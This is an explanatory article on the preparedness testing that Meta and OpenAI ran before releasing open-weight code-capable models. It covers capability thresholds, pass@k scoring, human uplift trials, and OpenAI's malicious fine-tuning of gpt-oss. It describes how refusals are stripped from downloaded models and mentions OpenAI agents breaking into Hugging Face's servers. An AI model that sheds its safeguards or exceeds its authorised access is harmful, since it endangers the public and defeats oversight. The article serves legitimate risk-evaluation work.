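# Preparedness evaluations before the open-weight release of code-capable models

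## Open weights and the tests made before publishing them

A language model, once trained, is a very large file of numbers. The numbers are its parameters, or weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model produces useful text or working code, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can then run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. (The term is not the same as "open source", which refers to published source code. Some models are both.)

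Before publishing the weights of a model that can write and run code, some developers test whether it could help people carry out serious cyber, chemical or biological attacks. These preparedness evaluations look for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, and developers judge the results against a written risk framework. The developer explains the results and its case for release in a preparedness report. Meta has published such an assessment for its coding model, Code World Model, and OpenAI has published one for its gpt-oss models.

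### What a downloader can do

Most people use AI models as a hosted service. The model runs on the company's computers, so the company can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. For example, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

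Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used. They can train it further on data of their choosing (fine-tuning) or remove its refusals, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. They can also keep the model, whatever the developer later decides. Removing refusals is common. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", slang for a model that no longer refuses. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is too strong for ordinary users, who will probably run the model unchanged, but it is about right for the determined attackers these tests are about.

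Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because the developer cannot recall or repair the copies that other people hold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, describes a "lack of meaningful post-release interventions". Tests can therefore change the outcome only if they are run before release.

Defenders value the same freedoms. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,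 replied that he doubted open weights make safeguards easier to develop. A preparedness evaluation addresses only whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish, so it cannot settle that dispute.

### Why coding ability matters

To repair a program, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, works out where it doesn't do what its author intended, runs it in a terminal (a text window for entering commands), watches it fail, changes something and runs it again. Someone looking for a security flaw to attack does nearly all of the same things, but finishes by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access or control, instead of a patch. It is hard to see how a developer could train a model to be good at one task and not the other.

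A recent OpenAI model shows how close attack and defence are, because it found software flaws, helped to exploit them and helped to fix them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives the company's figures. Researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. It also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. These are the vendor's own figures for a specialised model that it keeps on its own servers, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous any open-weight model is.

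Scores have also risen quickly. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string, usually by exploiting a flaw. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A developer could therefore be relying on badly outdated results after only a few months. Once a model reaches a certain standard of coding, Meta would typically test its cybersecurity capabilities.

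### What a preparedness report contains

The report takes the company's earlier framework, which describes dangers in general, and applies it to one model. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is a short example of this kind of report. It begins with threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use a model to bring about a catastrophe. Meta attaches capability thresholds to these scenarios. The thresholds are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the framework requires safeguards or forbids release. The report then gives test results for the new model and for three existing models used as baselines. It also lists limitations. For instance, Meta's teams gave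 the model only two basic tools and did not test it in a realistic corporate network with working defences. The report ends with Meta's decision to place the model at "moderate" risk and release it.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the framework behind that assessment, calls for more detail. Meta commits to reporting how much time and money went into the tests, what access outside evaluators had and, where possible, how human experts did on the same tasks. It may redact trade secrets but will try to explain why. It will also update a report when a model moves from closed deployment to open release. OpenAI similarly treats the release of weights as a change that can make an earlier assessment obsolete.

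The developer writes the framework, chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides whether to release the model. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders may contribute evidence, but neither framework gives them a veto. This makes the limitations section important, since it is often the only place where a reader can learn what the developer did not try.

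### Where Meta and OpenAI draw the line

Meta (2025), in the first version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, started from the outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked back to the abilities that could produce them. Two of its cyber outcomes recur in its assessments of coding models:

- Cyber 1 is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice, with every patch installed and multi-factor login in use.
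- Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that defenders do not yet know about) in popular, well-secured software, before defenders can find and patch them. The scenario behind it concerns flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find.

Cyber 3 covered large-scale fraud and scams. A model that gave "significant uplift" towards one of these scenarios was high risk, and Meta would not release it. A model that would uniquely enable a scenario was critical, and Meta would stop developing it. Anything short of significant uplift was moderate. Meta did not set a numerical threshold for significant uplift. It acknowledged in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough for one, so experts and senior managers would decide.

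OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The harm of concern is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

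A High rating meant no release at Meta, whereas OpenAI will deploy a High model once its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The two policies differ less for open weights, because two of the safeguards OpenAI describes are monitoring how people use the model and restricting access to people it trusts, and it can do neither when anyone can download the weights.

Meta revised and renamed its framework in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework's wording on cybersecurity changed considerably.

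| | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Automated compromise of a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection | A substantially easier or cheaper cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
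| Test for "high" | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| Consequence of "high" | No release; reduce the risk to moderate | Release only with proven safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

The target for Cyber 1 is now easier, since the network needs only the security typical of its kind, not the best available, but the attack must now do great damage to count. The change to "high" is smaller than it looks, because Meta's teams also had to reduce the risk to moderate under the 2025 version. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is dated May 2026 but uses the 2025 wording.

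OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, and the current text is version 2, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level, still under the existing framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" for its newer training safeguards. Version 3 does not appear to have been published by late November 2026.

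### Three kinds of evidence

Automated tests are the cheapest and most common form of evidence. One program gives the model a question or challenge, and another marks the result. In cybersecurity, these tests are multiple-choice questions, capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing multi-step attacks. In biology, many are proxy evaluations, which use a harmless task to test a skill that a harmful task would also require, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol.

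A low score on such tests is more informative than a high one. Wallace and colleagues write that a poor result on their cyber tests strongly indicates that the model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks, while a good result does not establish that it has reached High. Meta accordingly uses its first round of tests to confirm that risk is absent and runs harder tests only if the model does well.

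Scores on CTFs often come as pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. With a hundred attempts it is over 99%. Meta's teams chose pass@10 for Code World Model because a CTF attempt either succeeds or fails, there are often several routes to the flag, and a real attacker can try more than once.

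The assumption of independence can greatly affect the estimate of pass@10. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts across twenty tasks might have a 5% chance at each task, giving a pass@10 of about 40%. Or it might solve one task every time and the other nineteen never, giving the same single-attempt average but a pass@10 of only 5%, which further attempts would not raise.

Meta's 2026 framework formally uses pass@10 scores to rate models. A model that scores below 75% in every category of simple CTFs is rated moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and delays deployment until it has run more realistic tests, such as an attack on a network of several machines with standard defences. The 75% threshold is lower than it sounds, because a model that succeeded in about 13% of single attempts would reach it if all the challenges in a category were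 equally hard.

All such scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model that refuses a question scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore aims to test a version with almost no refusals and the best available tools, and to include fine-tuning where it plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. Meta's 2026 framework also requires extra training in the dangerous domain before an open release. The most demanding form of elicitation is malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model for misuse as a worst-case test.

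In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up a half-useful answer and recognise when an impressive-looking one would fail in practice, which an automated grader may well miss. But the result depends on who the experts are and how long they have, and without a comparison group it cannot show how much the model adds to what people could do without it.

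A human uplift trial is meant to measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. Testers give one group the model and a control group only the existing tools, then compare how the two perform. Of the tests made before release, this one comes closest to measuring what a release decision depends on. It is also slow and expensive, and it usually uses a substitute task because testers can't ask volunteers to attack a hospital or culture a pathogen.

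Both companies start with automated tests and add more expensive kinds if the scores are high enough, so human testers may never examine a model that scores low. Meta describes its assessment of Code World Model as automated.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Suppose a new open-weight model could guide a moderately skilled person through breaking into a poorly defended company. That is part of its absolute risk, which is the risk it poses regardless of what else is available. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If a model that anyone could download last month does the job equally well, the marginal risk of the new release is close to zero, even though the company is no safer.

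Release decisions draw on both absolute and marginal risk. Meta concluded that Code World Model adds no frontier risk beyond what the AI ecosystem already contains, which is a claim about marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues measured both for gpt-oss, and gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. But the fact that nobody can undo a release might equally be a reason to give more weight to absolute risk.

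OpenAI's framework relies mostly on absolute levels, but one clause takes other developers' releases into account. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

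Any estimate of the risk a model adds depends on the baseline. In 2025, Meta defined an uplift study as one whose control group has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is instead defined by the help a novice gets relative to the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots existed. The same model could show a large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over the models people can already download.

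## Llama 3.1 405B: measuring what people achieve with the model

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024. It was among the strongest models of any kind at the time. *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, ranks it third of 67 models at its release and 162nd of 240 now. Its test results are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the way Meta tested it is still relevant because Meta ran human uplift studies on a model whose weights it was about to publish.

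Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes two studies, one on hacking and one on planning chemical and biological attacks. A separate paper by Meta's security researchers covers the hacking study in more detail. Meta had not yet published a risk framework, so it had no written threshold for judging the results.

### Hacking with and without the model

For the hacking study in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in offensive security, which means testing systems by attacking them. The other 31, classed as novices, had technical backgrounds but were not security experts.

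Each volunteer attempted two challenges of similar difficulty on Hack The Box, a service that hosts simulated machines for people to break into, and had an hour for each. In the first challenge they could use the internet but no language model. In the second they could also use Llama 3.1 405B in a chat window. The challenges followed the usual phases of an intrusion, in which the attacker maps the network, finds a weakness, exploits it to get in, and then obtains wider permissions on the machine. The researchers counted the phases each volunteer completed and timed each phase.

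With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without the model. One experienced volunteer found the model good at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying a specific exploit to try.

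Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent", but their data don't justify so strong a conclusion. A 22% improvement is not obviously marginal, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the study could detect only large effects.

Another problem is that everyone used the model in the second stage, after an hour of practice, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from the practice. If half the volunteers had started with the model, the researchers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the model. Other circumstances could have hidden a benefit from the model. Some volunteers had meetings to get to when the second stage overran, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted observers to have the complete output.

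### Planning a chemical or biological attack

In Meta's second study, teams of two had six hours to produce a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams paired two people with no formal training, and others paired two people who had some, along with practical experience in science or operations.

Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model, either the 405B version or a smaller one with 70 billion parameters. The model could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of scientific papers the researchers had preloaded. This was a more serious attempt to elicit the model's capabilities than the plain chat window in the hacking study. Experts then scored each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy, avoidance of detection and probability of success. They revised their judgements over several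 rounds, using a Delphi process, and Meta combined the scores into one total per plan.

Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or in separate analyses of each model and of the chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to the danger of such attacks. As a test of marginal risk, the study was strict in one respect, because the control teams had no AI model. Any uplift would have counted against Llama, even if models already available could have given the same help.

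The separate control group also makes this study better designed than the hacking study, and Meta ran a preliminary study to determine how many teams it needed. But Meta's account omits the number of teams and their scores, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study might have missed.

Meta also doesn't specify, in either of its papers, whether the volunteers in the uplift studies used a version that refused dangerous requests. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that Meta seemed to have tested only the safety-tuned model, although researchers had stripped the safeguards from its predecessor, Llama 2, for $200. The complaint is too broad, since Wan and colleagues used versions without safety training in a separate test of phishing (tricking people into compromising their own security). But if the volunteers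 used the safety-tuned model, they may have had less help than someone who downloads the model and removes the refusals.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is much less reassuring about the same generation of models. It reports that all three models questioned, including Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate instructions. It also disputes how much a novice is held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to put into words. The dialogues are evidence of what the models could explain, but without a comparison group, they can't show how much better a novice would do after reading the explanation.

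A later Amazon study suggests that the difference matters. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had more than 500 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Graders rated 19% to 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level, depending on the type of weapon, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

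### What a finding of no significant uplift can show

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. If this would happen fairly often, the result is not significant. This may be because the model is useless for the task, or because it helps but the study was too small to show it. A study's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and falls when people's results vary widely, as they did among Meta's novices.

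A larger study helps, but its result also depends on what the researchers count as uplift. For Gupta and colleagues, material uplift meant a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale. The improvement had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise one they had already written.

Uplift studies also measure the model and its user together. Meta's volunteers had one hour with the model in the hacking study and six in the planning study, whereas a determined attacker might spend months learning to use it, training it further or building tools around it. A finding of no significant effect is therefore better evidence about people with ordinary skill and little time than about the worst case.

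The result applies only to one model at one date. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such studies, recommends treating a single study as evidence about a "specific configuration", not about AI in general.

Two recent RAND studies of hacking show how quickly results can become outdated. One of them, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), describes a randomised trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half the participants had AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for participants with technical backgrounds, but the estimated effects of AI on completing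 whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Half of those with AI ran into refusals, which someone using a modified open-weight model could avoid.

Aguirre and colleagues published their results in May 2026. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that the AI available in April had made offensive hacking much more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The first study was accurate about the models it tested, but it was already a poor guide to the newest ones when it came out.

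### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A written plan for a biological attack doesn't show that its writer can grow a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

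Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. They received a goal, such as keeping human cells alive through three transfers to fresh containers, and had to find a procedure and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The core sequence was to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, as a proxy for building a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease.

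Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). These numbers are far too small to prove that the models were no use. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed.

The odds of success in the internet group were 5 to 71. If the models had doubled those odds, to 10 to 71, the success rate would have been

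10 / (10 + 71) ≈ 12%

or nearly twice the rate without them. The researchers calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. Even a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%, would have escaped the trial about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that cut success to a quarter and with models that more than double it.

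The results for individual tasks look somewhat better for the models. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, which included a pipetting exercise and a measurement task outside the core sequence. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

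To get more out of such sparse data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, which would mean a doubling of the success rate, so the estimate neither proves uplift nor rules it out. It does make an average effect much above 2.6 unlikely. However, the researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test fixed in advance.

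The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model diagnose the problem. For the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

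Nearly all of this work used models from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people may become better at using models and partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, a real attempt would also require obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, which participants did not have to do.

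### Why developers rely on automated tests

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped to run it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned deployment, so they can't run a trial like this in that time.

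The researcher thought finding people able to run such trials was a bigger obstacle than money, and estimated that one leading set of automated biology tests cost $2.9 million. But a developer can reuse an automated test on its next model, while a new trial needs new participants and often more expert time. In Amazon's study, for example, experts graded every attack plan four to six times.

Wan and colleagues used automated tests for much of their paper. In their phishing test, one language model played the attacker and another the victim, and a program scored 250 conversations for each model. The researchers called this approach fast and low-cost, but pointed out that simulated victims may not behave like real people. In another test, Llama had to attack a Windows server on its own. It mapped the network, but every exploit it tried failed. Meta's later assessment of Code World Model relied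 on automated comparison with public models.

Ruling out danger with automated tests has also become harder. According to the METR post, companies could once cite biology tests on which models did worse than experts, but models now beat the experts on most of them. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution when it could no longer use test results to confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

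The post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the automated tests are still a good guide. If a trial found a problem with a closed model already in use, the developer could tighten its safeguards. The researcher acknowledges that this approach does not work for irreversible releases. A developer that plans to publish weights would have to wait for the trial's results or release the model without them.

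## gpt-oss: training the model for misuse before releasing it

OpenAI planned to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in the summer of 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it twice. He attributed the first delay, in June, to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he wrote that OpenAI needed more time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take, as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reported. His reason, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* also quotes, was that published weights "can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, likewise said the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI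 delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

The second delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI released the model on 5 August in two sizes (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). They are called gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after their approximate parameter counts in billions. The larger one fixed 62% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, so it could clearly write and run code.

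On the same day, OpenAI published the study by Wallace and colleagues and a model card describing the new model and its tests. Except for a few reviewers whom OpenAI had consulted in confidence, outsiders could therefore read the case for release only once the release was irreversible.

### Testing what an attacker could turn the model into

Earlier developers of open-weight models often estimated possible harm by measuring how reliably a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this only tests the model as released, while a determined attacker can first retrain it to stop refusing or to be better at something harmful. They cite the Llama 3 report as an example, which is a little unfair because Meta's uplift studies measured more than refusals.

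One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how much this retraining can change a model's score. The test consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20%. The released gpt-oss scores about 0% because it refuses to answer. After OpenAI retrained the model, it scored higher than the experts.

Wallace and colleagues therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant data and a large computing budget, for example several million dollars' worth of processor time. They also assumed the attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This assumption makes sense for a release decision, because someone who could build such a model wouldn't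 need OpenAI's.

OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It had trained its own reasoning models with the same method and internal software. Few attackers would have had tools as good, so in this respect the test was probably harsher than a real attack would have been.

There were two kinds of malicious fine-tuning:

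- Anti-refusal training rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. It brought the refusal rate close to 0%, and the model remained about as capable on general tests as before.
- Domain-specific training makes the model better at a particular kind of dangerous task. An attacker might do this deliberately, but it could also happen by accident, when someone trains the model for legitimate security or scientific work.

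OpenAI gave the model both kinds of training for biology and for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework also tracks AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left that category out. They judged that gpt-oss was not close to High there and that a little more training was unlikely to change much, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on software and research tasks.

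Publishing a method for making a model more dangerous could help people misuse it, so Wallace and colleagues described theirs only in general terms, and OpenAI did not release the retrained models.

### The hacking experiment

For the cyber version, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions. Some were at high-school level, some at university level, and some had no difficulty rating. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web.

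The web access created a risk of cheating, because people often publish solutions to old competition challenges. The researchers used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to help list sites that carried solutions, then blocked those sites and any page that contained the flag. They didn't see the model cheat with its browser.

OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test. This is standard practice in machine learning, because a model may do well on challenges it has trained on merely by remembering them. For the same reason, OpenAI reports no university-level score for the retrained model.

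The second test used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium one, the model had to break into an imitation online shop by combining several weaknesses and moving from one machine to another. The tasks in the easier ranges included gaining wider permissions in a small network. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to be able to solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs, but they didn't test any professionals. They also acknowledged that the ranges were simpler than a real company's systems.

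OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, which it had judged to be well below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI could use the ordinary version of o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time on these tests.

On the professional challenges, the retrained model's pass@12 score was slightly higher than the original's but within the original's confidence interval, so the difference could easily be chance. It also remained below o3's score, a gap that the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts at only three percentage points.

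Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges without help. OpenAI also tested the models with a rough plan of the attack, but its two documents report different results. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which suggests that some succeeded with them. According to the model card, no model solved any range even with hints. The two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference. Either way, the result without hints matters more for autonomous attacks.

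### Other ways of raising the score

Reinforcement learning might have been the wrong method, so Wallace and colleagues tried others. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a stronger internal model, a precursor of o3. They also had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. None of the additional methods they tested improved the score by more than four percentage points, and none would have brought it to o3's level.

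An attacker can also just try again. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores for different numbers of attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the usual one for pass@k. A lower α means each further attempt adds less. For example, a model with a 5% chance per attempt would reach 75% after about 27 attempts if α were 1, but would need about 730 if α were 0.5.

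Based on the curve, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues call this estimate naive. The formula assumes that the score will approach 100% if the attacker keeps trying, but the model may never solve some challenges.

The figure of 367 attempts is more reassuring for some attacks than for others. Someone searching published source code for flaws on their own computer could probably make that many attempts, because nobody would notice the failures. But hundreds of failed attempts against a company's live network would probably attract attention.

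### Why the training helped so little

Malicious fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of the web, neither of which could help much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a cyber test, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

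(That the original never refused is also a reminder of how little protection refusals offer in this area. A CTF is a legitimate exercise, and a model that declined to do them would be annoying to the many people who use them to learn.)

The model's failures usually came from general weaknesses rather than a lack of security knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches too early, misused its tools or guessed the answer. Sometimes it used hints poorly. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss at length to carry out long tasks with tools, so training on 264 more challenges was unlikely to fix these weaknesses.

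This explanation makes the low scores more believable, but it also limits how long they remain useful. If general weaknesses held gpt-oss back, then a later model that is better at long programming tasks should also be better at hacking, even if nobody trains it on security challenges. The experiment therefore shows only that retraining for hacking was ineffective for this model, with this amount of data.

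The data were also narrow. Wallace and colleagues had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of real zero-days, which would matter most in a serious attack. An attacker with a collection of real flaws and exploits might have trained a model that was better at hacking, although it is hard to tell how much better.

### Biology

The biology version also had both kinds of training, and more practice using a web browser. Wallace and colleagues then gave it four main tests, most of which were proxy evaluations.

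The retrained model was good at answering written questions, including questions about tacit knowledge, but much worse at diagnosing failed experiments. On ProtocolQA, which uses errors inserted into published protocols, it remained below the expert baseline even though the researchers had added training data to address this weakness. It also scored below the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, a new test based on 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. OpenAI set that threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

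The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and lower on the other three tests. It generally scored higher than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, though often by a margin too small to distinguish from noise. On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the retrained and the original gpt-oss were significantly better than all three models.

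SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more automated tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio also examined the model by hand and gave it more open-ended design tasks. Overall, it found gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 but behind o3 in reliability and depth, according to the model card. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

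### The argument for release

OpenAI claimed that the absolute risk was below its High threshold because gpt-oss, even after malicious fine-tuning, was on the whole less capable than o3, which was itself below High. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also considered marginal risk. Some open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI thought it unlikely that the release would significantly advance what people could do with open weights.

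The cyber case relies almost entirely on the first claim. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with that of o3, which people could not download, and not with that of other open-weight models, so their cyber results provide little evidence about marginal risk. But the absolute result was quite strong in August 2025, because a model that cannot solve an easy simulated network without help is unlikely to automate attacks on well-defended real ones.

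The first claim is weaker for biology, since o3 was only just below High. It had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, as METR later pointed out. By the time of the gpt-oss release, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A model slightly worse than o3 was therefore below High by a fairly small margin, and much of that margin depended on how well the troubleshooting tests reflected real laboratory work.

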